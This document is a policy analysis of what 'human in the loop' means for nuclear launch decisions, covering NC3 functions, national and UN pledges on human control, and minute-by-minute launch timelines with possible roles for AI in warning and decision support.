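# What "human in the loop" means for nuclear launch decisions

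## What the phrase means and how a launch is ordered

"Human in the loop" means that a system cannot act until a person approves the action. In nuclear policy the phrase has become shorthand for a promise that a person will decide whether to launch, whatever computers do inside a nuclear force. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026, lists differently worded statements to that effect from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states.

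The promise has a narrow reading and a wide one. On the narrow reading, a person has final authority, which means that they give or withhold the last order and nothing fires without it. The wide reading adds upstream judgment, which means that before the final decision, people also judge whether the warning of an attack is real, how large the attack is, and which responses are worth presenting to the leader.

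A state could keep the first intact and lose most of the second without breaking any law or changing who holds the codes. Popular images of nuclear war make this easy to miss. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that people tend to picture a single dramatic decision by a head of state, when the decision is meant to come at the end of a long process that draws on many interdependent systems. Shanahan, a retired US lieutenant general, worries less about a machine launching missiles than about false confidence in the information that reaches the person who can order a launch.

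### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop when the system waits for their approval before acting. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. A person is out of the loop when the system acts without human involvement once it is running. The practical difference between "in" and "on" is that a system with a person on the loop will go ahead if that person does nothing.

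The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), a directive on weapons that can pick out and attack targets, does not contain the phrase "human in the loop". The Arms Control Association's statement that the department adopted the "in the loop" definition that year is therefore only roughly right. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complains that Pentagon officials, think tanks and world leaders keep citing a US requirement that does not exist.

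The directive sorts weapon systems into categories. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator." A human-supervised autonomous system also does this, but operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A typical case would be a ship's defenses against a salvo of incoming missiles. A semi-autonomous system engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches "in the loop" roughly to the semi-autonomous category and "on the loop" to the supervised one. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), a 2023 revision kept the core definition but replaced "human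 operator" with "operator." In 2026 the White House ordered another update.

These categories fit nuclear weapons badly because they are based on who selects the target. That is the right question for a drone that searches a battlefield, but a ballistic missile flies to a point that planners chose beforehand, often long before any crisis. In almost every imaginable case, then, a human selected the target, whether or not anyone judged that a nuclear war should begin.

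The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to handle the "timing of when to fire," provided that people keep control over the choice of targets. On a literal reading, a computer that launched missiles at human-chosen targets whenever its sensors indicated an attack might count as semi-autonomous. That would be odd, because commentators equate this category with having a human in the loop. A defender of the directive could reply that the glossary defines target selection as determining that a target "is to be engaged," and that nobody has determined this until someone gives an order. This reply is fair, but the need for it suggests that the drafters had other weapons in mind.

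Even in its original setting, the semi-autonomous category leaves a lot to the machine. The system may find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, and rank the ones selected. The operator then chooses among the targets the machine has found, so the idea of a human in the loop was already mostly about the last step.

For nuclear weapons, a person is in the loop if a launch cannot happen until someone with the authority to order it does so. A person would be on the loop if a system began a launch sequence that a leader could cancel. These terms describe human control over a particular function, and a nuclear force has many, so asking whether a human is in the loop is of little use without specifying the function. For example, software that filters satellite images runs all day with nobody approving each result, while a launch still requires a human order.

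### NC3 and launch authority

NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. It consists of the people, procedures and equipment that warn leaders and carry their orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that the American version has 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. They include early-warning radars, infrared satellites that watch for missile launches, communications satellites hardened against attack, a flying command center for the president, and aircraft that relay orders to submarines.

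According to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) systems collect information about threats, pass it to the president, help advise on possible responses, carry the president's choice to the forces, and control how the forces apply it. The first three functions happen before the president chooses, so software can be an integral part of NC3 without handling a launch command.

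It is also hard to define what NC3 includes. Shanahan notes that many ordinary military networks and sensors feed into the nuclear enterprise or could. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, report that in China the term refers primarily to software and applications for command and control, while the American term covers the whole infrastructure for monitoring, planning, deciding and directing forces. Two governments could therefore make the same promise about NC3 but mean different equipment.

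Launch authority is the legal and practical power to order the use of nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone holds it and can ask for advice but needs nobody's agreement. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then the country's most senior military officer, told Congress he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the "chain of command." Officers must obey only lawful orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

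India has publicly described a different structure. A January 2003 statement makes a Political Council, chaired by the prime minister, the only body that can authorize nuclear use (Prime Minister's Office, 2003). A separate Executive Council, chaired by the national security advisor, supplies inputs for the decision and carries out the Political Council's directives. The statement mentions alternate chains of command but does not specify how the Political Council reaches agreement or what happens if its members cannot meet. Ramana and Borja (2020) found that no Indian government had officially issued a newer doctrine.

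Pakistan also uses a council, whose members must reach consensus before a launch, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* In Russia, the president, the defense minister and the chief of the general staff each have access to the nuclear codes, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Senate Committee Hearing on Presidential Nuclear Strike Authority* says it is unclear whether a launch needs all three. A comparison in War on the Rocks places Russia and France closest to the American model, in which one person decides. China's procedure is largely unknown to outsiders, but a 2004 Chinese military text suggests that authority lies with the Central Military Commission, or perhaps with its chair alone. North Korea's revised constitution, which appeared online in November 2026, strengthens Kim Jong Un's authority over the nuclear forces, according to Cole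 (2026) in *North Korea drops new constitution*.

A council involves more people in the final decision, which may slow a rash leader, but it protects less against bad information. If every member reads the same incorrect briefing, a consensus rule means more people approve a decision based on the same error.

### From detection to launch

An American launch in response to an apparent attack would proceed roughly as follows. Satellites detect the heat of missiles leaving the ground, and radars later pick up objects in flight. A warning system combines the data so that officers can assess whether an attack is under way. It compares readings from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar, because a fault in one should not appear in the other. The president then joins an emergency conference with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff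 and other commanders, who describe the attack and explain the options. The president can choose one of the prepared plans in the satchel that a military aide carries nearby, an alternative from US Strategic Command (which is responsible for nuclear forces) if time permits, or no launch for now. To order a launch, the president proves their identity with codes from a card and sends the order to the Pentagon and Strategic Command, and crews then carry it out.

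Detection, assessment, briefing, choice, order and execution may all have to fit into minutes. But a president could also have days to think, for example before ordering first use during a conventional war. The Congressional Research Service finds no legal barrier to such an order apart from the laws of armed conflict. Even then, the president would depend on information from other people and machines.

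### Automation, AI and four jobs for software

Computers were part of this process long before modern AI. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet early-warning system called Oko malfunctioned and falsely reported that American missiles were on their way.

Older automation of this kind follows rules that engineers wrote down. A program might, for example, raise an alarm when a heat source stays above a set brightness for a set time. If the alarm proves false, someone can find the threshold and change it. Developers instead train most current AI models on examples, and the models' rules take the form of millions or billions of numerical settings that no person wrote. Su and colleagues point out that it can be hard to establish how such a model reached its conclusion, and that there have been too few nuclear crises to supply much training data. A developer can fill the gap with a simulation, but the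 model will then learn whatever its designers assumed when they built the simulation.

Still, the Oko failure did not involve machine learning, and a simple rule in the wrong place can mislead a leader as thoroughly as a neural network can. AI mainly expands the range of work that software can do. That work falls into four roles.

Sensing software turns raw signals into detections, such as a flash that it labels a missile launch. Assessing software combines detections to estimate how many missiles there are, where they came from, where they are heading, and how certain those estimates are. Proposing software drafts, filters or ranks responses. Executing software carries out a decision, from formatting and sending the order to releasing a weapon. A decision-support system gives a human decision-maker information, assessments or recommendations, so it may sense, assess or propose. A promise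 that a person will give the final order restricts only the executing software.

It is uncertain how far AI has moved into the first three roles. In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighboring systems almost certain. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, had said that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and would keep a human in the loop. The two accounts are hard to reconcile without knowing where each man thinks NC3 ends, but both men expect AI to be used on the information that leaders base their decisions on.

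### A free choice on a false picture

Suppose that only a country's president can order a nuclear launch, and the government has pledged that no machine ever will. The country is fighting a border war. One night its satellites record three bright plumes near a neighbor's missile fields, which are in fact burning fuel depots. The air force recently installed a single AI model, trained on simulated attacks, to clean up the data from both satellites and radars. The model finds tracks in the radar clutter that match the plumes, so the radar data, once an independent check on the satellite data, now contains the same error. A second program puts the probability of an attack at 97 percent. A third ranks the possible responses by how many of the country's own missiles would survive, which puts an immediate strike at the top of the list and waiting on the second page.

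The president asks whether the staff are sure, and an aide reads out the 97 percent figure. Nobody threatens her or rushes her more than the deadline requires. She understands her powers, thinks for four minutes, and approves the strike.

The president could have refused, and there would have been no launch, so by the narrow reading a human decided. Yet no person judged whether the reported missiles existed, and she had no particular reason to say no. Leaders have always depended on other people's reports, and a tired analyst could have made the same error. But the staff could have asked an analyst what the plumes looked like, and a colleague might have disagreed. Here the staff had only a number to pass on. For "a human decides" to mean more than the president's approval did that night, people would have to be able to judge, question or stop something earlier in the chain. The phrase "human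 in the loop" does not specify which judgments people must make, or how anyone could verify that they are making them.

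## What governments have promised

Since 2022, governments have put promises about human control of nuclear weapons into strategies, joint statements, a US statute and reports to a treaty conference. In December 2025, the UN General Assembly also adopted a resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Most of these promises are a sentence or two long. They differ mainly in which part of the process they cover: the work that informs a leader's decision, the decision itself, or the steps that carry it out.

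### Informing, deciding and executing

The broadest wording comes from the United States, the United Kingdom and France. In August 2022 they sent a joint working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognizes five nuclear-weapon states. The Arms Control Association quotes their promise to keep people involved in, and in control of, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That October, the Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy, promised a human "in the loop" for the same kinds of action, covering the president's decisions both to start and to stop using nuclear weapons. On its face, the word "informing" commits the three governments to human judgment in the warnings, assessments and options that precede the final order, as well as in the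 order itself.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a much narrower promise. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This covers only the decision itself, so a state could automate everything before it and still keep the promise. But it is the only promise in this group that two nuclear rivals made jointly.

In Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress made it policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. A positive action is one that somebody has to take, so failing to object would not count. On that reading, the principle excludes a system that transmits a launch order by itself unless an officer stops it, which would leave the officer only on the loop. The principle applies only after the president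 has decided, and "should not compromise" is weaker than a ban.

Other governments' promises are harder to interpret. Britain's defense AI strategy of June 2022 promises that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times," however the country uses AI in its strategic systems. This protects political leaders' authority but leaves open who checks the information they receive. China's November 2025 white paper on arms control calls for humans to take "ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems," to prevent unauthorized actions. Preventing those is a different problem from preventing a leader from authorizing a launch because of a false warning.

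India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" would remain under human control. That wording could cover moving weapons or raising their readiness as well as firing them. In its reply to a UN request for views on military AI, Pakistan supported meaningful human control over decisions on nuclear use and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it.

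Russia was late to make a statement of this kind. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, found no such statement from Russia, only a consensus among Russian experts that human judgment should remain central. Russia then declared in its national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (unofficial translation). This wording is broad and would still allow machines a large role.

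The 2022 wording on "informing and executing" has spread beyond its three original sponsors. It appears almost unchanged in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in South Korea. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the Blueprint, but China, Russia and India did not.

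| Text | What it covers | Is AI named? | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK defense AI strategy, June 2022 | Political control of the weapons | Yes | National policy |
| US-UK-French working paper, August 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | No | Political commitment |
| US Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Informing and executing decisions | Not in the pledge | National policy |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Informing and executing decisions | Yes, as its subject | Non-binding |
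| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Alongside the pledge | Political commitment |
| Section 1638, fiscal year 2025 | Executing the president's decisions | Yes | Statement of policy in a statute |
| Pakistan's reply to the UN | Decisions on use | Yes, as its subject | Statement of position |
| China's white paper, November 2025 | Ultimate responsibility; "relevant" weapons systems | Not in the pledge | National policy |
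| General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes | Non-binding |
| India's statement, February 2026 | Decisions regarding nuclear weapons | Not in the pledge | Statement of position |
| US report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | Informing and executing decisions | Not in the pledge | Statement of policy |
| Russian report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Human judgment in the nuclear field generally | Not in the pledge | Statement of policy |
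| French report to the NPT conference, 2026 | Refers back to the 2022 working paper | Not in the 2022 pledge | Statement of policy |

The United States has kept its pledge in place across a change of administration, but with slightly different wording. In 2022 it promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. In a 2026 report, the Trump administration promised one "in all cases" for informing and executing those decisions. On a strict reading, the older version applies to each critical action separately, while a single person somewhere in the process might satisfy the newer one. The drafters may only have wanted a shorter sentence, but the pledges are so brief that there is little besides their wording to interpret.

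Negotiators also dropped the wide wording from the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The original version recommended human control over "informing and executing" nuclear decisions as a best practice for governments. Shanahan points out that the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Shanahan also notes that the 2022 working paper does not mention AI. The three governments presented their promise as long-standing policy, with the advantage that it covers a simple rule-based alarm as well as a neural network. But the promise does not specify what extra checks, if any, a system that nobody can fully explain would need.

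### What "informing" could require

Saltini describes using AI to automate more of the vetting of possible missile launches before anyone informs military and political leaders. A government that had promised human control over "informing" could apply the promise to this software in several ways. It could require an analyst to examine the evidence for each suspected launch before passing it on, have an officer review an assessment compiled entirely by the software, or let the software do everything except brief the president. The aide who read out the 97 percent figure in the earlier example was a human involved in informing a decision, so a government could cite that aide as proof that it had kept its promise.

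It is also unclear which activities count. Shanahan lists monitoring the situation and drafting nuclear plans among the functions of nuclear command in US doctrine, and both inform a decision. Su and colleagues find that discussion of AI in NC3 has focused on strategic warning, targeting and decision support, all of which could also inform a decision.

Some of the relevant software is outside NC3. Shanahan cites image-recognition models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI program, and language models that staff use to frame a problem before analyzing it. Their results can enter a broader assessment unlabeled, so a leader may not know that AI contributed. He wants US security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has been used in assessments that support nuclear options. Without a requirement like this, a government could sincerely promise human control over the information behind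 nuclear decisions and still be unable to trace where that information came from.

The word "critical" narrows the promise, but how much depends on who interprets it. A program that discards blurred satellite images might be classed as routine, even though it could discard the image showing that supposed missile plumes came from a fuel fire.

No state has published a list of the actions that must stay under human oversight, and Su and colleagues conclude that states have yet to define them. Secrecy is one likely reason, since a detailed list would show an adversary which parts of the warning system depend on machines. Saltini stresses that nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems differ between countries, so a list that suits one country might not suit another.

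But a government could name a function, such as confirming an attack warning, without revealing how its sensors work. The wish to keep options open probably matters more than secrecy. Saltini (2023) found in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states see value in AI for situational awareness, early detection of threats and decision support. A strict definition of "informing" would restrict these activities.

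### The General Assembly vote

In October 2025, Mexico introduced a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* calls it the Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in these systems.

In the adopted resolution, which does not bind states, the Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons." It also asks them to report voluntarily on how they carry out those policies, without compromising national security.

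The resolution is broader than the 2022 pledge because it covers whole systems, not only "critical" actions. It may also be weaker, because an arrangement with a human on the loop could satisfy it. Someone who supervises a warning program and can switch it off has oversight of the system, even if nobody approves what the program reports. In the preamble, however, the Assembly expresses concern that AI could distort the conditions in which leaders decide and leave them less time to respond.

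The First Committee approved the resolution by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it on December 1 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. A United Nations press release lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States as the nine opponents in the Assembly. China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favor.

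In the preamble, the Assembly takes note of the US-Chinese affirmation of 2024 and of the French and British promise on informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. Although all four governments had made such promises themselves, none supported the resolution. The United States, France and Britain voted against it, and China abstained.

Russia gave its reasons before the committee vote, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). Its delegate said that separating AI in nuclear systems from the wider question of strategic stability would be counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should lead any discussion. He called the initiative premature because states share no definition of AI or of human control, and argued that declarations made without shared definitions would be speculative and open to many interpretations. Russia had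 raised a similar objection to the term "meaningful human control."

The United States objected that a companion resolution on military AI in general risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralized control over a critical technology (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The Arms Control Association treats the American vote on the nuclear resolution as consistent with that view. This seems plausible, but it does not explain the British and French votes, since neither country voted against the companion resolution.

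The United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records that some supporters also had doubts. Switzerland voted in favor but regretted that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons or set out the follow-up work concretely enough. It abstained on a paragraph about AI's technical limitations, which in its view mixed ordinary digital faults with weaknesses particular to AI. Egypt also voted in favor, but complained that Mexico had given up much of the text's ambition to seek agreement and that the nuclear-weapon states had still withheld their support.

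The Assembly put the subject on the agenda of its next session, which opened in the fall of 2026. RSIS considers the resolution a key platform for continuing dialogue, while the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) calls it a cautious move limited by rivalry and uneven commitments. The Indian, American, Russian and French texts of 2026 are national statements, not agreements. As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

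### Are vague promises worth having?

The best argument for vague promises is that governments are willing to make them. Russia wants definitions first, but Biden and Xi reached their understanding without any, and they probably could not have agreed on a list of warning functions at the same meeting. Once the wording exists, other governments can adopt it or press their rivals to do so. Britain encouraged other nuclear states to match its 2022 commitment, and Pakistan later made a similar appeal. A government that handed launch decisions to a machine would now be breaking a public promise, which other states and its own officials could invoke against it.

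Shanahan warns that the perception that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilizing, even if it is false. A public promise that a person will decide, even a vague one, may ease that fear a little. Shanahan considers the Biden–Xi statement important, but only a first step.

Critics can reply that governments give up very little by making these promises. Shanahan himself describes handing launch authority to a machine as among the best understood risks and relatively easy to prohibit. As far as he could see in 2025, nobody was planning to do it, so a promise not to may change no one's behavior. There is also no simple way to check whether a government is keeping its promise.

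Governments can also agree on wording but mean different things by it. Saltini's 2023 study found that all five NPT nuclear-weapon states accepted the idea of "humans-in-the-loop," but that it was unclear how far their interpretations overlapped. One government might believe that another had agreed to human checks on attack warnings, when the other had meant only human control of the final order.

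On balance, the narrow promise seems worth having. Most people would recognize a violation, and rivals accept it partly because it requires little of them. But the evidence that it is becoming a norm comes from repeated wording, not from changes to any nuclear force. Vagueness is a bigger problem in the promise about "informing," because almost any arrangement that includes a person could satisfy it. Even a short public list of the functions it covers, such as confirming that an attack is real before the warning reaches the leader, would make that promise more specific.

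## Where people judge between sensor and order

A government that wanted to name the functions under human control could start from an existing list. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of a public Department of Defense handbook, lists five functions of NC3: force management, planning, situation monitoring, decision-making and force direction. People make judgments in all five. Most force management and planning happens before a crisis, but the other three may have to fit into the half hour between a missile's launch and its arrival.

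### The five functions

Force management covers the assignment, training, deployment, maintenance and supply of nuclear forces, according to the doctrinal definitions Shanahan sets out. Commanders use reports on the condition of weapons and crews to judge which are fit for duty, which gives planners a force they can count on. Software could predict when parts will fail. *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), the Federation of American Scientists' report on a workshop of 30 officials, researchers and other specialists, records a consensus that this use carries little risk. That seems right, since a technician usually has time to inspect a part before relying on the prediction.

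Planning starts with guidance from the president, the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Strategic Command and the regional commands nominate and vet targets, and the Defense Intelligence Agency estimates how well each would withstand a nuclear explosion. Engineers model the structure, using simplifying assumptions, and reduce the result to a "vulnerability number" in a database. This process produces a set of prepared strikes for the option menu, so a president who picks one also accepts judgments that engineers and planners made long before. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to re-rank targets as new intelligence arrives. The workshop participants placed planning and targeting among the riskier uses. They noted that AI would need a lot of data about adversaries' forces and intentions, and that theory or biased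 information would be a poor substitute for facts.

Situation monitoring uses satellite, radar and intelligence data to assess whether an attack is under way. The Department of Defense describes four steps. Sensors detect and report events, analysts then combine the reports with intelligence, staff call the sensor sites to check the automated displays, and finally a commander makes the assessment. For North America, this is the head of NORAD, the US-Canadian aerospace defense command, who judges whether the sensor data is valid. The head of Strategic Command assesses threats elsewhere.

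Software already does much of the detecting and tracking, but human operators still interpret the results, according to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Agahi suggests that other models could compare a plume's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect that a sensor is failing.

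The workshop participants counted early warning as a low-stakes use, even though a mistake there could start a nuclear war. They had in mind rule-based programs that merge streams of data, and they worried less about results that people have time to check. Their reasoning would not apply to a trained model working to a deadline of minutes, because the model would not follow fixed rules and people would have too little time to check its results.

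In the decision-making stage, the president uses the assessment to choose among the options. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, studied this stage at Congress's request and conducted 33 interviews with experts, including retired heads of Strategic Command. They found that in the fastest cases the president would probably be briefed by voice or video call, without the kind of visual aids that presidents have for hurricanes. The Air Force was then leading work on a decision-support system to address this. The workshop participants saw the most risk in decision support, particularly in software that predicts how an adversary will behave.

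Force direction carries the president's choice to the forces. It also covers orders to stop an operation or disable weapons. Officers at the Pentagon check that the order comes from the president and turn it into a coded message, and crews check the codes before launching. These officers and crews mainly judge whether the order is genuine, not whether the reported attack is real. Saltini and colleagues think AI could route messages through networks under attack by an adversary faster than people can. The workshop report mentions using AI to verify identities and signals.

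### One warning from launch to response

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives a minute-by-minute timeline of an American response to a Russian missile attack. The National Security Archive (2019) describes Blair as a former launch officer for America's land-based Minuteman missiles and a persistent critic of keeping them on high alert. His times are estimates, but they show the order in which people would receive information.

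About a minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the hot plume of the rising missile. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command document that is partly redacted and may have been superseded. The document defines detection as distinguishing a launch or nuclear explosion from background noise such as auroras and solar glare. Commanders can adjust how readily the system reports an event, but no setting eliminates false reports.

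Analysts then classify the launch, a step the 2011 instruction calls discrimination. They use features such as the missile's location and direction to separate threatening launches from harmless ones, like a scheduled space launch. Regional commanders overseas have very little time to take cover from short-range missiles, so they accept more false reports in exchange for speed. For an attack on North America, however, the instruction requires unambiguous warning.

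In the regional system, an operator must take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, to send a missile report. This protects against an accidental release but not against a mistaken belief, because the same person takes both actions. In a crisis or war, the site commander can reduce the requirement to one action.

By minute four in Blair's timeline, the warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command have to report no, medium or high confidence that missiles threaten North America. According to Chambers and colleagues, analysts consider the international situation as well as sensor data, so an alarm on a quiet day should look less credible than the same alarm during a war.

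If confidence is medium or high, staff contact the president and connect advisers to an emergency conference between minutes four and nine. Less serious events may go only to a conference of officials, who can conclude that the warning was false. At minute nine, the head of Strategic Command spends about a minute briefing the president on the threat, the response options, their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and a recommendation. Blair notes that in both exercises and real events, senior advisers sometimes fail to join in time, and that those who do join listen silently unless the president asks for their views.

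Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between minutes 10 and 15. Chambers and colleagues state that a reported attack must pass the two-sensor check before it counts as a viable threat, but in Blair's timeline, the president has heard the options and a recommendation before the radars detect anything. The two accounts are compatible if the early briefing is provisional and the radar data then confirms or contradicts it. Even then, the radar check, one of the main protections against a false alarm, may come while the president is already deciding.

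The president deliberates until about minute 17, tells the Pentagon which option to execute, and proves their identity with codes. Officers then format and send an order, about half the length of a tweet, containing the chosen option, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews authenticate it by minute 22, and the land-based missiles leave their silos over the next five minutes. American submarines begin launching only at minutes 35 to 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed.

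From minute 17 onward, nobody in Blair's sequence has the job of judging whether the attack is real. People can still make mistakes in these later steps. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

### A time budget in minutes

Blair gives no timeline for a submarine-launched attack on the United States. But he estimates that American submarines would launch from minute 35 to 40 and that their missiles would hit Russia at minutes 50 to 60, which implies a flight of very roughly 15 to 20 minutes. The submarine columns below apply those flight times to an incoming missile. They use Blair's durations for every step except the president's deliberation, on the assumption that the first American missile leaves its silo just as the attack arrives.

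| Step (minutes after the attacker's launch) | Intercontinental missile | Submarine missile, 15-minute flight | Submarine missile, 20-minute flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the plume | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warning teams report their confidence | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staff reach the president and advisers | 4–9 | 4–9 | 4–9 |
| Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 9–10 | 9–10 |
| President deliberates | 10–17 | No time left | 10–15 |
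| President gives the order and proves identity | 17–17.5 | 10–10.5 | 15–15.5 |
| Pentagon formats and sends the order | 18–20 | 11–13 | 16–18 |
| Crews authenticate it and unlock missiles | 20–22 | 13–15 | 18–20 |
| First American land-based missile leaves | 22 | 15 | 20 |
| First incoming warheads arrive | 27–30 | 15 | 20 |

With a 15-minute flight, the president would have to decide as soon as the briefing ended. A 20-minute flight leaves five minutes to decide, but most of the land-based missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived, because the full launch takes another five minutes. Staff might save time by cutting steps short, but a submarine could shorten the flight by firing from closer to the coast. Blair also expects stealthy submarine-launched cruise missiles to escape detection altogether.

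The target matters as much as the flight time. A few submarine missiles aimed at Washington might leave the silos intact but kill the president, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) points out that getting a usable decision from a successor would then be very difficult. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the leadership the most worrying case for decision time. American submarines at sea create much less pressure to decide quickly, since they could still respond after an attack.

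Published figures for the time available differ mainly because they measure different intervals. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts the flight of a Russian missile at about 30 minutes. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts the time needed to launch a response, which it gives as two minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines. That leaves at most 28 minutes for detection, assessment, briefing and decision if the response uses land-based missiles, and 18 if it uses submarines. The two-minute figure matches Blair's estimate, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2024), and the time his crews take to fire the first missile after receiving the order.

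*AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions* (Higgins, 2025) puts the time available to decide on retaliation, once a launch is detected, at less than 20 minutes. In Blair's timeline, the president gives the order 16 minutes after the satellite detects the launch, but other people use much of that time to establish what is happening and get the president on the line. The Congressional Research Service (2018) reports estimates of less than ten minutes for the president to absorb the information, review the options and decide. This is close to Blair's eight minutes, one for the briefing and seven for deliberation.

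Lewis estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to decide, after subtracting the time needed to establish that an attack is under way and to assess whether it is a false alarm. Blair's estimate of seven minutes is consistent with this if Lewis is counting from when the radars have finished confirming the attack. In Blair's timeline, that could be as late as minute 15, two minutes before the president has to choose. The president would then have roughly seven minutes to think about a possible attack, of which only the last two or three may come after it is confirmed.

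Faster detection would give leaders little extra time, because satellites already detect the plume within about a minute. Chambers and colleagues conclude that in a large attack even perfect detection would gain only seconds or minutes, since the missiles' flight time sets the limit. Higgins hopes that AI will give leaders more time by analyzing the data faster. Minutes four to nine, when staff are assembling the conference, are probably the most promising place to save time, although better phone connections might help there as much as AI. The workshop participants warned that AI analysis could instead encourage leaders to decide sooner and speed up the conflict.

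### When leaders have days

The Congressional Research Service noted in 2018 that even during the Cold War, a nuclear war could have started in ways other than a surprise attack. Chambers and colleagues think the United States is most likely to consider using nuclear weapons quickly after an adversary has used them in a regional war. The president might then feel pressure to respond within hours or a few days, but would have no fixed deadline.

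In that situation, warning sensors could show where a strike came from and where it landed, but the president would also want to know why the adversary fired, what damage the strike did, what forces the adversary has left, and how allies are reacting. Analysts would have to piece this together from intelligence, military reports and diplomacy. The National Security Council, where the president meets senior national security officials, would probably be the main forum. Chambers and colleagues describe a back-and-forth process in which new information changes the options and a president can ask planners to revise them.

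Intelligence could also give warning before anyone fires. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyzed allows for warning from minutes to days or longer before hostilities, probably from intelligence sources. Signs might include movements of an adversary's nuclear forces or intercepted orders, but analysts can recognize unusual behavior only if they know what is routine. Chambers and colleagues found that the US government had let this kind of monitoring weaken since the Cold War.

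They also acknowledged that better early intelligence could lead officials to read too much into an adversary's actions, but considered this risk manageable because such warnings are meant to prompt planning rather than a launch. They may have underestimated the risk. The analysts who assess a sudden missile alarm take the international situation into account. If faulty intelligence earlier in the crisis has convinced them that an attack is coming, a false alarm will look more credible, and their assessment could become a weaker safeguard.

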